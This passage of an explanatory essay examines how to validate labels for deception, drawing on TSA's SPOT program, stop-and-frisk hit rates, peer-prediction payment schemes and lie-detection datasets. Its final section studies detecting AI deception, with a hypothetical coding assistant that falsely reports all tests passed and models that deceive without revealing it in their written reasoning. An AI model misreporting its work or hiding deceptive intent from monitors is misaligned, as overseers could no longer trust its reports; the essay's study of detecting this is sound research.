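and it is the same for "truthful". The procedure therefore flags every accented traveler whom the officer believed and every other traveler whom the officer accused. Those are the 20% of marks that departed from the accent rule, and half of them were right. If the developer reverses them, the file will accuse everyone with an accent and nobody else. It will still be right half the time, but a model will now predict it perfectly.

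A flagged label may not be wrong, even in material that is easier to judge. On a standard set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors this approach flagged did not match the ones people recognized.

### Paying annotators to agree

Economists have proposed improving labels by paying annotators in ways that reward honest effort. Peer prediction is a family of such payment schemes for work that nobody can check, such as students' grading of one another's essays. The simplest scheme pays an annotator for matching another annotator chosen at random. Everyone could then earn the maximum by marking every clip "truthful", so better schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

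The table shows one such scheme for the imaginary checkpoint. An annotator earns one unit for matching a second annotator's mark on a clip, minus the chance that the two would match if their marks were shuffled among the clips. The careful judges in the table are equally good at spotting lies and truths, and their errors are independent.

| What all the annotators do | Agreement | Chance agreement | Average payment |
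|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everyone "truthful" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge carefully and are right 54% of the time | 50.3% | 50% | 0.003 |
| Judge carefully and are right 70% of the time | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Mark people with an accent "deceptive" | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If all the officers follow the accent rule, they earn six times as much as they would by working carefully and being right 70% of the time, and the rule takes no effort. An officer who instead ignores accents and studies each traveler's answers will match the others only half the time and earn nothing.

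In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that this problem is general. They argue that annotators can always see more than one thing about a case. For example, a student who glances at an essay sees its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without reading the argument. If a scheme has only the annotators' reports, and no prior knowledge of how the different signals behave, there is no way to tell which signal it is paying for. When careful judgment takes effort, there will always be situations in which every annotator is better off reporting the signal that is easier to see.

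The theorem shows what can happen, but people may behave better in practice. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which participants reported honestly under such schemes, and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Officers might also coordinate without a scheme, since a shared stereotype would lead them to the same answers. Gao and colleagues recommend paying annotators for agreement with a trusted evaluator on a random sample of cases and a flat fee for the rest. They prove that, for the peer-prediction schemes they examined, this method needs no more checks by the evaluator than combining those checks with peer prediction. The method still requires someone who can evaluate the sample well, and payment cannot help an honest officer detect a lie that leaves no trace in the clip.

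### How much of a label set surface features can reproduce

A developer can learn more by making assumptions about which features matter. With these assumptions, the developer can use a construct-blind predictor, which receives only features that should not be enough to do the task. If it matches the labels nearly as well as a full model does, the full model's agreement with the labels is poor evidence that it has learned the property they are meant to record.

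In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the LieCatcher team, built such predictors for public datasets that developers use to check AI judges and reward models. One predictor used only a response's length. Another used spelling fragments, punctuation, formatting and a count of hedging words. A third was designed to predict how the dataset's makers had produced the response. In four of the five datasets, each label marks the better of two responses, so random guessing would match 50% of the labels.

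| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels matched from surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |

The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses, so it has no comparable figure. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the labels as a check, and the predictors did worse.

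The predictors seemed to find little that indicated the label in most of the datasets when they saw one response at a time. They did much better when they could compare the two responses in a pair, which is how developers normally use these datasets. RewardBench was designed to prevent a preference for long answers from helping, but the shorter answer is the better one in 59.7% of its pairs, so a model could gain by preferring short answers. Results were closest to chance on RM-Bench, which has each response in three styles and pairs them in every combination, so that style is a poor guide to the label. By contrast, surface features matched 99.6% of the labels in a dataset from an overlapping group of researchers, where the labels depended entirely on how each response had been generated.

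Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between the blind predictor's score and the best score a person could reach. If people could match at most 70% of MT-Bench's votes, for example, an AI judge that matched 68% would show almost no ability beyond reading surface features.

The blind predictor can score high even when the labels are right, because a surface feature may be a valid cue. In the LieCatcher interviews, lies tended to be longer than truths, so a predictor that counted words would have some success even against known truth. Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to reproduce than labels that depend on how a pair was built. They cannot tell whether their account of which labels are easy to reproduce is incomplete or the MT-Bench votes largely reflect a preference for length. Even that preference might be partly reasonable if the longer answers were more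 complete.

A low score doesn't show that labels are valid either. Any predictor would score low on labels assigned by coin flips, and a predictor without birth dates would score low on labels assigned by the astrologers' rulebook. The test is most useful when the developer limits the predictor to features that nobody would defend as signs of lying, such as the color of a traveler's coat or the camera that filmed the clip.

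### Changing one thing at a time

Chen and colleagues also tested the judges directly, by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changed. The verdict should change when the edit changes the property being judged and stay the same when it doesn't. Neither half of the test means much alone, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict is always right when the property hasn't changed, and one that changes its verdict after every edit is always right when it has.

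The property Chen and colleagues chose was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Harmless edits changed the formatting, tone or word order. Meaningful edits widened the claim, for instance from one region to all regions, or made it firmer by deleting "may". Three people independently judged whether the second sentence in each of 478 pairs claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that had worked as intended according to a majority of these readers. They dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, both of which made sentences longer, because the readers could not agree on whether the added wording changed the claim.

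They then had seven language models grade each sentence, and they set a cutoff for each model so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of meaningful ones.

| Kind of edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 5.5% |
| Makes the claim broader | 38.3% |
| Makes the claim firmer | 26.2% |

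The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the meaningful edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. All seven models were small or inexpensive, so the averages may not apply to the strongest models. Some of the insensitivity may come from coarse grading, since a model could detect a small change without moving its grade past the cutoff. But a model that misses two-thirds of the meaningful edits would still score very well on a test that measures only consistency.

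This design replaces one human judgment with another, so the three readers could share a mistake. But any two of them agreed 85% of the time, and comparing two sentences is easier than detecting a lie.

Only half of the test applies easily to lie judgments. An actor could record the same answers with and without a foreign accent. If officers judged the two versions differently, they would be responding to something that could not have changed whether the answers were true. The other half is harder because a developer cannot turn a truth into a lie by editing a clip. "I packed the suitcase myself" becomes a lie if someone else packed the suitcase, but the recording would stay the same. The developer would need recordings of a speaker who had told both truths and lies, and would have to know which statements were true.

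When an edit leaves a story's truth unchanged but changes the judge's verdict, the change counts against the judge only if the edited feature is no guide to lying. If an editor removes most of the details from a truthful story, the story is still true, but a sensible judge should trust it less because details are evidence of honesty.

### Comparing labels with other measures

Psychologists have used a related set of comparisons since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ (convergent evidence), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other traits (discriminant evidence). Without the second comparison, a researcher could mistake a general good or bad impression for the trait.

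Suppose officers watch clips of travelers and rate each one for deception and nervousness. Interviewers then question the same travelers and make the same two ratings.

| Officers' "deceptive" rating compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Interviewers' "deceptive" rating | 0.15 |
| Interviewers' "nervous" rating | 0.40 |
| Officers' own "nervous" rating | 0.70 |

These invented figures would suggest that the officers' "deceptive" rating mostly measures nervousness. Part of the 0.70 could arise because the same officers made both ratings, and an officer who dislikes a traveler may rate them badly on everything. The 0.40 is more informative because different people made the two ratings. Real judgments have a similar problem. Hartwig and Bond's judges distrusted people who seemed incompetent, and a developer could discover that without knowing who had lied.

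Agreement between two methods supports a label only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. If interviewers distrust accents as the officers do, their ratings will agree with the officers' because of that shared bias. A search of the suitcase or a check of travel records would be a better comparison than another person's impression, because its errors are unlikely to depend on accents.

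A negative control tests for an effect where the target property could not have caused one. A developer could film volunteers reading the same true statements from a card, then ask officers to mark those who seem deceptive. Nobody in the clips is lying, so lying cannot be the reason if officers mark volunteers with accents more often. Bowyer and colleagues did something similar when they ran their mugshot classifier on people with no known connection to crime. The choice of control matters because some controls leave other explanations open. Wu and Zhang's test with shuffled labels, for example, could not rule out a difference between photo sources.

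### A file of "suspicious behavior" labels

Suppose a company offers a developer 20,000 checkpoint clips, each marked by three officers as "suspicious" or "not suspicious", with no record of what happened to the travelers. If the company claims only that the marks record officers' reactions, consistency among a representative group of officers may be enough evidence. If it claims that the marks identify people who are doing or planning something wrong, the following results would count against that claim.

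| Test | Result that would count against the file | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Officers who watch the same clip separately agree no more than chance | The clips may leave out what officers see in person |
| Construct-blind predictor | The checkpoint lane, the time of day and the traveler's clothes predict the marks almost as well as the full video does | Wrongdoing may really differ between lanes or times |
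| Paired edits | Marks change when an actor repeats the same performance with a different accent | The actor may have changed more than the accent |
| Convergent comparison | Marks have almost no correlation with the results of baggage checks or structured interviews | The other measure may be the faulty one, or may cover a different offense |
| Discriminant comparison | Marks follow ratings of "nervous" or "odd" more closely than any other measure of wrongdoing | Nervousness may be a weak but real sign |
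| Negative control | Officers mark some groups of volunteers more often when all are following the same harmless script | The volunteers may not have followed it equally well |

The table omits high agreement, high held-out accuracy and a confident result from Dawid and Skene's method because officers who share a prejudice would produce all three. The developer should be wary of "cleaning" the file with a tool that flags surprising labels before the other tests are done, since that could remove the exceptions to a prejudice and, with them, the evidence of it.

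Failures on the paired edits and the negative control would be the most damaging, because the developer controls what differs between the clips and can repeat the test with more actors or volunteers to rule out other explanations. A strong blind predictor is easier to dispute, because the company could reply that different lanes have different passengers, much as TSA did about its airports. Several failures of different kinds would be much harder to explain away than any one alone.

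A file that passed every test would deserve more trust, but the tests would cover only the cues that someone had thought to examine. All the officers might be reacting to signs of exhaustion, for example, and a developer who had tested only for accents, clothes and lanes would have no reason to notice. If exhausted travelers were no more likely than others to be smuggling, the officers' marks would still be worthless as a record of wrongdoing, and the developer couldn't find that out without knowing what was in the suitcases.

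## Testing labels against known truth

If the developer could open some of the suitcases, the results would help show whether the officers' marks are correct and whether the clips contain enough information to predict the truth, whoever labels them. The developer needs both answers to decide what to do next.

| | The clips can predict the truth | The clips cannot predict the truth |
|---|---|---|
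| The labels agree with the truth | Train on the labels | Find out what the judges knew that the clips leave out |
| The labels do not agree with the truth | Keep the clips and replace the labels | Collect a different kind of evidence |

LieCatcher's interviews belong in the bottom left cell. Its players spotted lies no better than chance, but a classifier trained on the same interviews, labeled with the known truth, did much better.

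### Mixing in cases with known answers

A developer can check labels by seeding, or mixing cases with known answers into the ones that judges are labeling. At the imaginary checkpoint, the developer could recruit volunteers and toss a coin for each. Volunteers who get heads carry a dummy package and deny it, while the rest carry an ordinary suitcase and tell the truth. The officers don't know which travelers are volunteers. The developer can then compare the officers' marks with the coin tosses to see how often they catch a lie and how often they accuse a truthful person.

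This takes more volunteers than one might expect, because officers who are right 54% of the time look a lot like officers who are guessing. The number of cases needed to tell an accuracy of p from 50% is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of mistaking guesswork for something else at 5%, counting unusually low scores as well as high ones. The 0.84 gives the developer an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For an accuracy of 54%,

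n = (0.98 + 0.84 × 0.498)² / 0.04² ≈ 1,220.

| Judges' true accuracy | Cases needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 54% | 1,220 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A developer who seeded only 100 cases and found 54 correct marks could not rule out any accuracy between about 44% and 64%.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose 30 volunteers record 40 clips each, and each volunteer either always lies or always tells the truth. Officers who misjudge one clip of an honest-looking liar will tend to misjudge the others. If the correlation between any two results from the same volunteer is 0.1, the 1,200 clips are equivalent to about 245 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced Kohli's nine AI judges to about two votes. The developer can avoid much of this loss by having every volunteer record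 as many lies as truths, because an honest face then raises the officers' accuracy on the truths about as much as it lowers their accuracy on the lies.

About half the seeded cases should be lies, even though real travelers rarely lie. If only 1 volunteer in 1,000 lied, a test with 1,220 volunteers would probably include one liar, and the developer would learn almost nothing about how often officers catch lies. The developer can instead measure the two error rates on a balanced set, then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a person marked "deceptive" is to be lying at the real rate of lying.

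Seeding has a weakness because a volunteer with a dummy package may not behave like a smuggler. Officers who failed the test could raise this objection, but they would still need other evidence that they can recognize real smugglers.

### The government's test of SPOT

An outcome test uses real people instead of actors and checks judgments about them against what happened next, such as whether a search turned up anything. GAO counted about 61,000 SPOT referrals at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Officers sent about 8,700 of these passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or about 0.6% of everyone SPOT had singled out.

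Even 0.6% could be a good result if the police would have arrested a far smaller share of passengers searched at random. The Department of Homeland Security's 2011 validation study tried to make this comparison. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers they had picked using SPOT and 71,589 they had supposedly picked at random. The study counted a passenger as high-risk if the screening led to an arrest or turned up fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes it counted.

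A random comparison group was the right idea, but GAO found that officers had not treated the two groups alike. SPOT passengers started the screening with enough points to have triggered a referral, while random passengers usually had few or none. Officers required the same point total in both groups before calling the police, so SPOT passengers were more likely to meet a police officer, which had to happen before any arrest.

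Suppose officers sent 14% of SPOT passengers to the police, as they did in 2011 and 2012, but only 1% of randomly selected passengers. If the police then arrested the same share of each group, SPOT would produce 14 times as many arrests per passenger screened, even if the officers had no skill. In the actual arrests, all the randomly selected passengers had fraudulent documents or prohibited items. Most of the SPOT passengers had neither, and the reasons for their arrests included outstanding warrants, drunkenness and disorderly conduct.

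The outcomes that didn't depend on the police had a different problem. Officers knew how each passenger had been chosen, and may have searched the randomly chosen ones less carefully because they expected to find nothing. One of the study's outside advisers suggested having some officers select passengers and others screen them, which would have fixed the problem if the screeners hadn't known how each passenger was chosen.

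The passengers in the random group were not chosen very randomly either. Some officers called out a number such as "seven" and stopped the seventh passenger. Local managers decided which checkpoints would take part and when. July to September 2010 accounted for 61% of the random passengers but 33% of the SPOT passengers, so seasonal differences among travelers could have affected the results. The contractor inspected only 17 of the 43 airports, nine of them in the last two months.

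At least one flaw in the study worked against SPOT. Some airports excluded from the random group types of passengers whom managers thought it unreasonable to search. GAO describes these passengers as potentially lower-risk, and excluding them would have made the random group look riskier and SPOT less effective by comparison. Nobody can calculate the net effect of the errors for and against SPOT, so the study leaves open whether SPOT beat random selection, and by how much.

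The same study tested SPOT's indicators one by one, using the database of referrals. It reported that 14 of 41 indicators were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When GAO reanalyzed the full set of records, it found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. The department objected that GAO had used different statistical techniques. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's method and then extended it to all the records.

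Neither count is good evidence of whether the indicators work, even setting aside GAO's doubts about data quality. With 247,630 referrals, a correlation as small as 0.004 would be statistically significant. The records also include only passengers who were referred. A passenger who earned many points for one behavior needed fewer from others to be referred, so an indicator that would be mildly informative among everyone in line can look useless or even reassuring among referred passengers.

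Even a fair comparison with random selection might not show that officers were reading behavior. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar program in another country, where passengers whom officers had selected for their behavior were more likely than randomly selected passengers to be sent for further questioning. When the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes, the difference disappeared, and they concluded that it had more to do with profiling than with behavior. Researchers could not easily run the same check on SPOT because its referral database had no place to record a passenger's race or gender.

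### What hit rates leave out

Police stops provide far more outcomes than airports do. In 2016, Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff published an analysis of about three million stops by New York City police over five years. The stops were part of the stop-and-frisk program that Rambachan and Roth later used in their simulations. Goel, Rao and Shroff focused on stops in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. For each one, they used what the officer knew before the search to estimate the chance of finding a weapon.

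In more than 40% of these stops, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1%. Officers could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to turn one up. They had recorded their reasons for each stop on a standard form, and "furtive movements" was among the most common. But Goel and colleagues could approximate their full statistical model with a simple score based on three other reasons: a suspicious object, a suspicious bulge, and the sights or sounds of a crime. An officer's impression of furtive movement added little to these more concrete observations.

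This is better evidence about suspicion than the SPOT figures because it compares many stops that officers made for different recorded reasons, but it covers only people whom the police stopped. The hit rate, the share of searches that find something, also has two general weaknesses as evidence.

First, officers usually search only people they suspect. Suppose they search 1,000 travelers and find contraband on 20, a hit rate of 2%. If 2% of all travelers carry contraband, the officers' suspicions are no better than chance. If only 0.1% do, a suspected traveler is 20 times as likely as the average traveler to be carrying something. The search results alone can't show which is true, or how many smugglers went unsearched. Random searches would solve both problems, but officers would have to do many of them when the offense is rare. If 1 passenger in 1,000 was carrying something serious, the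 71,589 random searches in the SPOT study would have found only about 72 of them.

Researchers often test for prejudice by comparing hit rates between groups. They reason that if searches of one group find less, officers must be searching that group on weaker grounds. This test can suggest prejudice where there is none and miss it where it exists, because a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while prejudice affects how much risk officers require before they search someone. In the table, officers search 200 people from each of three groups.

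| Group | Lower-risk people searched | Higher-risk people searched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, each with a 10% chance of carrying contraband | 100, each with a 50% chance | 30% |
| B | 180, each with a 10% chance | 20, each with a 50% chance | 14% |
| C | 100, each with a 5% chance | 100, each with a 55% chance | 30% |

Suppose officers search people from groups A and B whenever the chance of a hit is at least 10%. The standard is the same, but B's hit rate is less than half of A's because B has fewer high-risk members. The officers search people from group C when the chance is only 5%, a lower standard of suspicion, but C's hit rate is the same as A's. An analyst who had only the hit rates would wrongly infer prejudice against B and miss the prejudice against C.

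Estimating each person's risk separately, as Goel and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because officers may have noticed something they did not write down.

### Early success with fake hotel reviews

Outcome tests and seeding both check the labels. A developer who wants to find out whether the inputs can predict the truth has to train a model on known truth instead of the judges' labels.

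In the best-known early attempt, in 2011, Myle Ott and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. It was right nearly 90% of the time, while their best human judges managed about 60%. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) reports that the team took 400 real reviews from travel websites such as TripAdvisor and paid crowdworkers to write 400 fake ones.

The two sets of reviews therefore differed in more than honesty. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) point out in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* that the real reviewers had stayed at the hotel, while the crowdworkers typically never had. The classifier could have learned to detect familiarity with the hotel instead of honesty. Bowyer and colleagues found the same flaw, a difference in sources, in Wu and Zhang's photographs of "criminals". In the hotel reviews, the flaw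 would not matter to a website that only wants to remove this kind of fake review, but it makes the 90% figure a poor guide to how well text reveals lying in general. A later dataset, the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, separates dishonesty from unfamiliarity by labeling invented reviews of unfamiliar products and hotels differently from dishonest reviews of familiar ones.

Kleinberg and Verschuere ran a cleaner comparison. They asked people online to describe their most important plan for the coming week. Half described their own plan, and half pretended that someone else's plan was theirs. The researchers trained a model on 1,313 of these statements and tested it on the other 327, then had people judge almost all of the test statements.

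| Who decided | Correct overall | Lies caught | Truths recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People who could overrule the model | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People who could adjust its score by up to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

As with LieCatcher, the statements contained evidence of lying that people missed. People who saw the model's verdict and could change it eliminated its entire advantage, mostly by shifting the verdicts on lies toward "truthful".

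With 325 statements, the test was too small to tell 50% accuracy from 54%, so these people may have been no worse than Bond and DePaulo's judges. The model was also tested on statements that people had written under the same instructions as its training data, which is the easiest kind of test for a model.

### Lies that leave no trace in the text

A model that had learned something general about lying should also work on lies from other settings. Velutharambath and Klinger collected 14 English datasets with known or presumed truth, including reviews, opinions, court testimony and games, and trained a language model on each. Most of these models did best on the dataset they were trained on, and transfer worked best between similar datasets. No verbal cue was consistently linked to lying across all 14. In eight of the datasets, liars said "I" more often, contrary to a common theory that they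 say it less to distance themselves from the lie.

High accuracy can hide a complete failure to detect lies. In a dataset of messages from the strategy game Diplomacy, only 5% were lies, and a model reached 95% accuracy without correctly identifying a single one. The dataset would suit a developer who wants to test a model against both actual lies and human judgments of them, because senders recorded whether each message was a lie and recipients recorded whether they believed it.

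Velutharambath and Klinger then worked with Kai Sassenberg on *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, which tries to isolate the effect of lying on a text. They define a statement as deceptive if the writer doesn't believe it, whether or not it is true. In the later versions of their experiment, participants each chose a statement they firmly believed, such as that camels store fat in their humps, and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite. Because the same people wrote both, and some of them believed the false version, neither the writer's identity nor the facts revealed which argument was deceptive.

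The researchers tested the standard verbal cues to deception on three collections totaling about 2,800 German and English arguments. No cue correlated significantly with deception in any collection. Models trained on the arguments performed close to chance, as did ready-made language models, which tended to call an argument truthful if it was factually plausible. The same kinds of trained model scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on an older collection of essays about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, where guessing scores about 0.5. The researchers suspect the models had picked up regularities in how that collection was made.

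Another possible explanation is that someone who argues against a deeply held moral belief shows real signs of discomfort that someone arguing about camels does not. The researchers acknowledge that their participants had little at stake and that a paid liar may write much like a debater, who is not usually trying to hide a belief. Their failure to find cues therefore applies most clearly to prepared arguments on impersonal subjects.

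The missing correlations are also weaker evidence than they may appear. The English collection has 804 texts. If the researchers tested 100 features and corrected for testing so many, a correlation would have to reach about 0.12 to count as significant. Most of the valid cues in the LieCatcher interviews could have been weaker than that. The models' poor performance is stronger evidence, because a model can combine many weak cues. But the largest models tested, GPT-4o and a Llama 3.3 model, are now far behind the best available, and a stronger model might find patterns that they missed, if any exist.

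### Videos from one setting to another

In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models on facial movements, gaze, expression and sound from three public video datasets. They first tested each model on other clips from the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | Setting | Clips | Accuracy of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | Courtroom | 108 | 59–76% |
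| Bag of Lies | People describing pictures in a laboratory | 325 | 54–59% |
| Miami University | People describing someone they like or dislike | 320 | 53–58% |

Lies and truths were about equally common in all three, so guessing would score about 50%.

When the researchers tested models on datasets they had not been trained on, the best average accuracy was 59.69%, and reaching it took a new training method and several training datasets. Accuracy also varied widely across models and datasets, so one good result could badly mislead a developer about what to expect elsewhere. One model, trained on the audio from both laboratory datasets, was right about 69% of the time on the courtroom clips but 43% of the time on clips from a television game show. Other models trained in the same way on the same two datasets scored between 44% and 53% on the courtroom clips.

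A public competition the following year, *SVC 2025*, produced similar results. Of the 21 teams that submitted final results, the winner reached 62.4% accuracy. The runner-up was two percentage points less accurate but had a much higher F1 score, 57.0 compared with the winner's 43.9, which suggests that the winner's correct answers came largely from one of the two classes. *SVC 2026* describes a larger collection, with 1,675 clips of 213 people, which may make such scores less dependent on luck.

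These accuracies are slightly better than the 54% that people achieve, and well above their 50.5% with silent video. So the clips may contain something to learn, but not enough for a dependable lie detector, and little of it seems to carry over from one setting to another. Replacing all of the officers' marks with the truth would not remove these limits.

### When the truth travels with something else

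The courtroom clips gave the highest scores, but this may be partly due to a flaw in the data. According to *Can lies be faked?* (2022), Mambreyan and colleagues found a strong gender bias in that dataset. A speaker's sex helps predict the label, so a model can score well by telling men from women.

Suppose women speak in 70% of a dataset's deceptive clips and 30% of its truthful ones. A model that labels every woman a liar and every man truthful will be right 70% of the time, and it will do as well on new clips from the same source. Checking the labels won't expose the problem, because they may all be correct. At an airport, where women lie no more often than men, the model would be useless and unjust.

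Guo and colleagues' best result on the courtroom clips, about 76%, came from a model that used only sound. A voice usually reveals the speaker's sex, so this result fits the worry about sex, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on it. Courtroom lies also have much higher stakes than laboratory lies, and some may be easier to detect. The dataset is too small to separate these explanations confidently.

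Repeated speakers can cause the same problem. The original 121 courtroom clips show only 56 speakers, and some of the clips come from the murder trial of Jodi Arias. If clips of one defendant appear in both the training and the test data, a model can recognize the defendant and repeat the earlier label. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a speaker's clips in either the training data or the test data.

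The Miami videos avoid both problems by design. Each of the 80 speakers told two truths and two lies, so neither sex nor identity can predict which statements are lies. Models tested on these videos were right only 53–58% of the time. This is probably a fairer estimate than the courtroom figure of what such models can learn about ordinary, low-stakes lies. A developer who has to use data without this balance can run a predictor that receives only the speaker's sex to see how much of a model's accuracy sex could explain.

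Even with better balance, the courtroom labels would still depend on verdicts. Labels are more reliable when people are instructed to lie, but the lies are less realistic. None of the datasets discussed here has both reliable labels and realistic lies.

### What would count as the truth about an AI system

Researchers agree that a label for human lying should record whether the speaker said something he or she did not believe, but they disagree about how to establish this for AI systems.

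*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) examines the problem for detectors of "strategic" deception by language models. A stick insect deceives birds by looking like a twig, but it has no strategy. To call a model's false statement strategic, a researcher has to judge how the model would have behaved in other circumstances, and a single transcript doesn't show that.

Suppose a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed, but the log shows that two failed. The log is strong evidence that the report was false, but the assistant may have misread the log, or it may write "all tests passed" at the end of every job. A researcher could rerun the assistant with small changes, such as telling it that failed tests carry no penalty. If it then reports the failures correctly, a strategic explanation becomes more plausible. Researchers can't rerun a person this way, so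 in one respect AI deception should be easier to study than human deception. But a change in wording can alter a model's answer for many reasons, and the researcher still has to decide which of them amount to a motive.

The usual laboratory solution is to tell the subject to lie. This works reasonably well with people, because the instruction doesn't change what they believe about the suitcase. But language models readily take on roles, and it is unclear whether a model that plays a liar on request is actually deceiving anyone. If it isn't, a detector trained on such examples might learn to recognize role-playing, much as the hotel-review classifier may have learned to recognize people who had never visited the hotel. The detector could then miss a model that misleads its users without being asked to.

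Researchers can also look for an intention to mislead in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The specialists who labeled DeepSeek-R1's outputs for *DECOR* had access to this reasoning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts such labels for current models, with reservations about relying on them. One reason for caution is that if a model deceives without revealing it in its written reasoning, its answer would be labeled honest, and these are the cases developers would most like a detector to catch.

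A third approach is to build the detector in simple settings, where the labels are clearer, and hope that it works in complicated ones. Detectors of human lies that did well on one collection often failed on the next. Detectors for AI models might transfer better, because researchers can inspect a model's internal computations, and a trace of deception there might be more stable than a tone of voice. But testing this in complicated settings requires labels that researchers don't have.

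Some of the conflict is about belief itself. Velutharambath and colleagues could ask participants what they thought about camels before asking them to argue the opposite. A language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, so an earlier answer is weaker evidence of what it "believes", if the word applies at all. The 2025 paper argues that it is especially hard to attribute beliefs to a model in simple conversations, where clear-cut examples are also easiest to collect.

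A developer can avoid part of the dispute by choosing a narrower target, such as whether a coding assistant's report matches the test log. That question has a definite answer, so a program can label thousands of reports without relying on anyone's opinion. A model trained on those labels would detect false test reports, including honest mistakes. Calling it a deception detector would require separate evidence that it can tell mistakes from lies.
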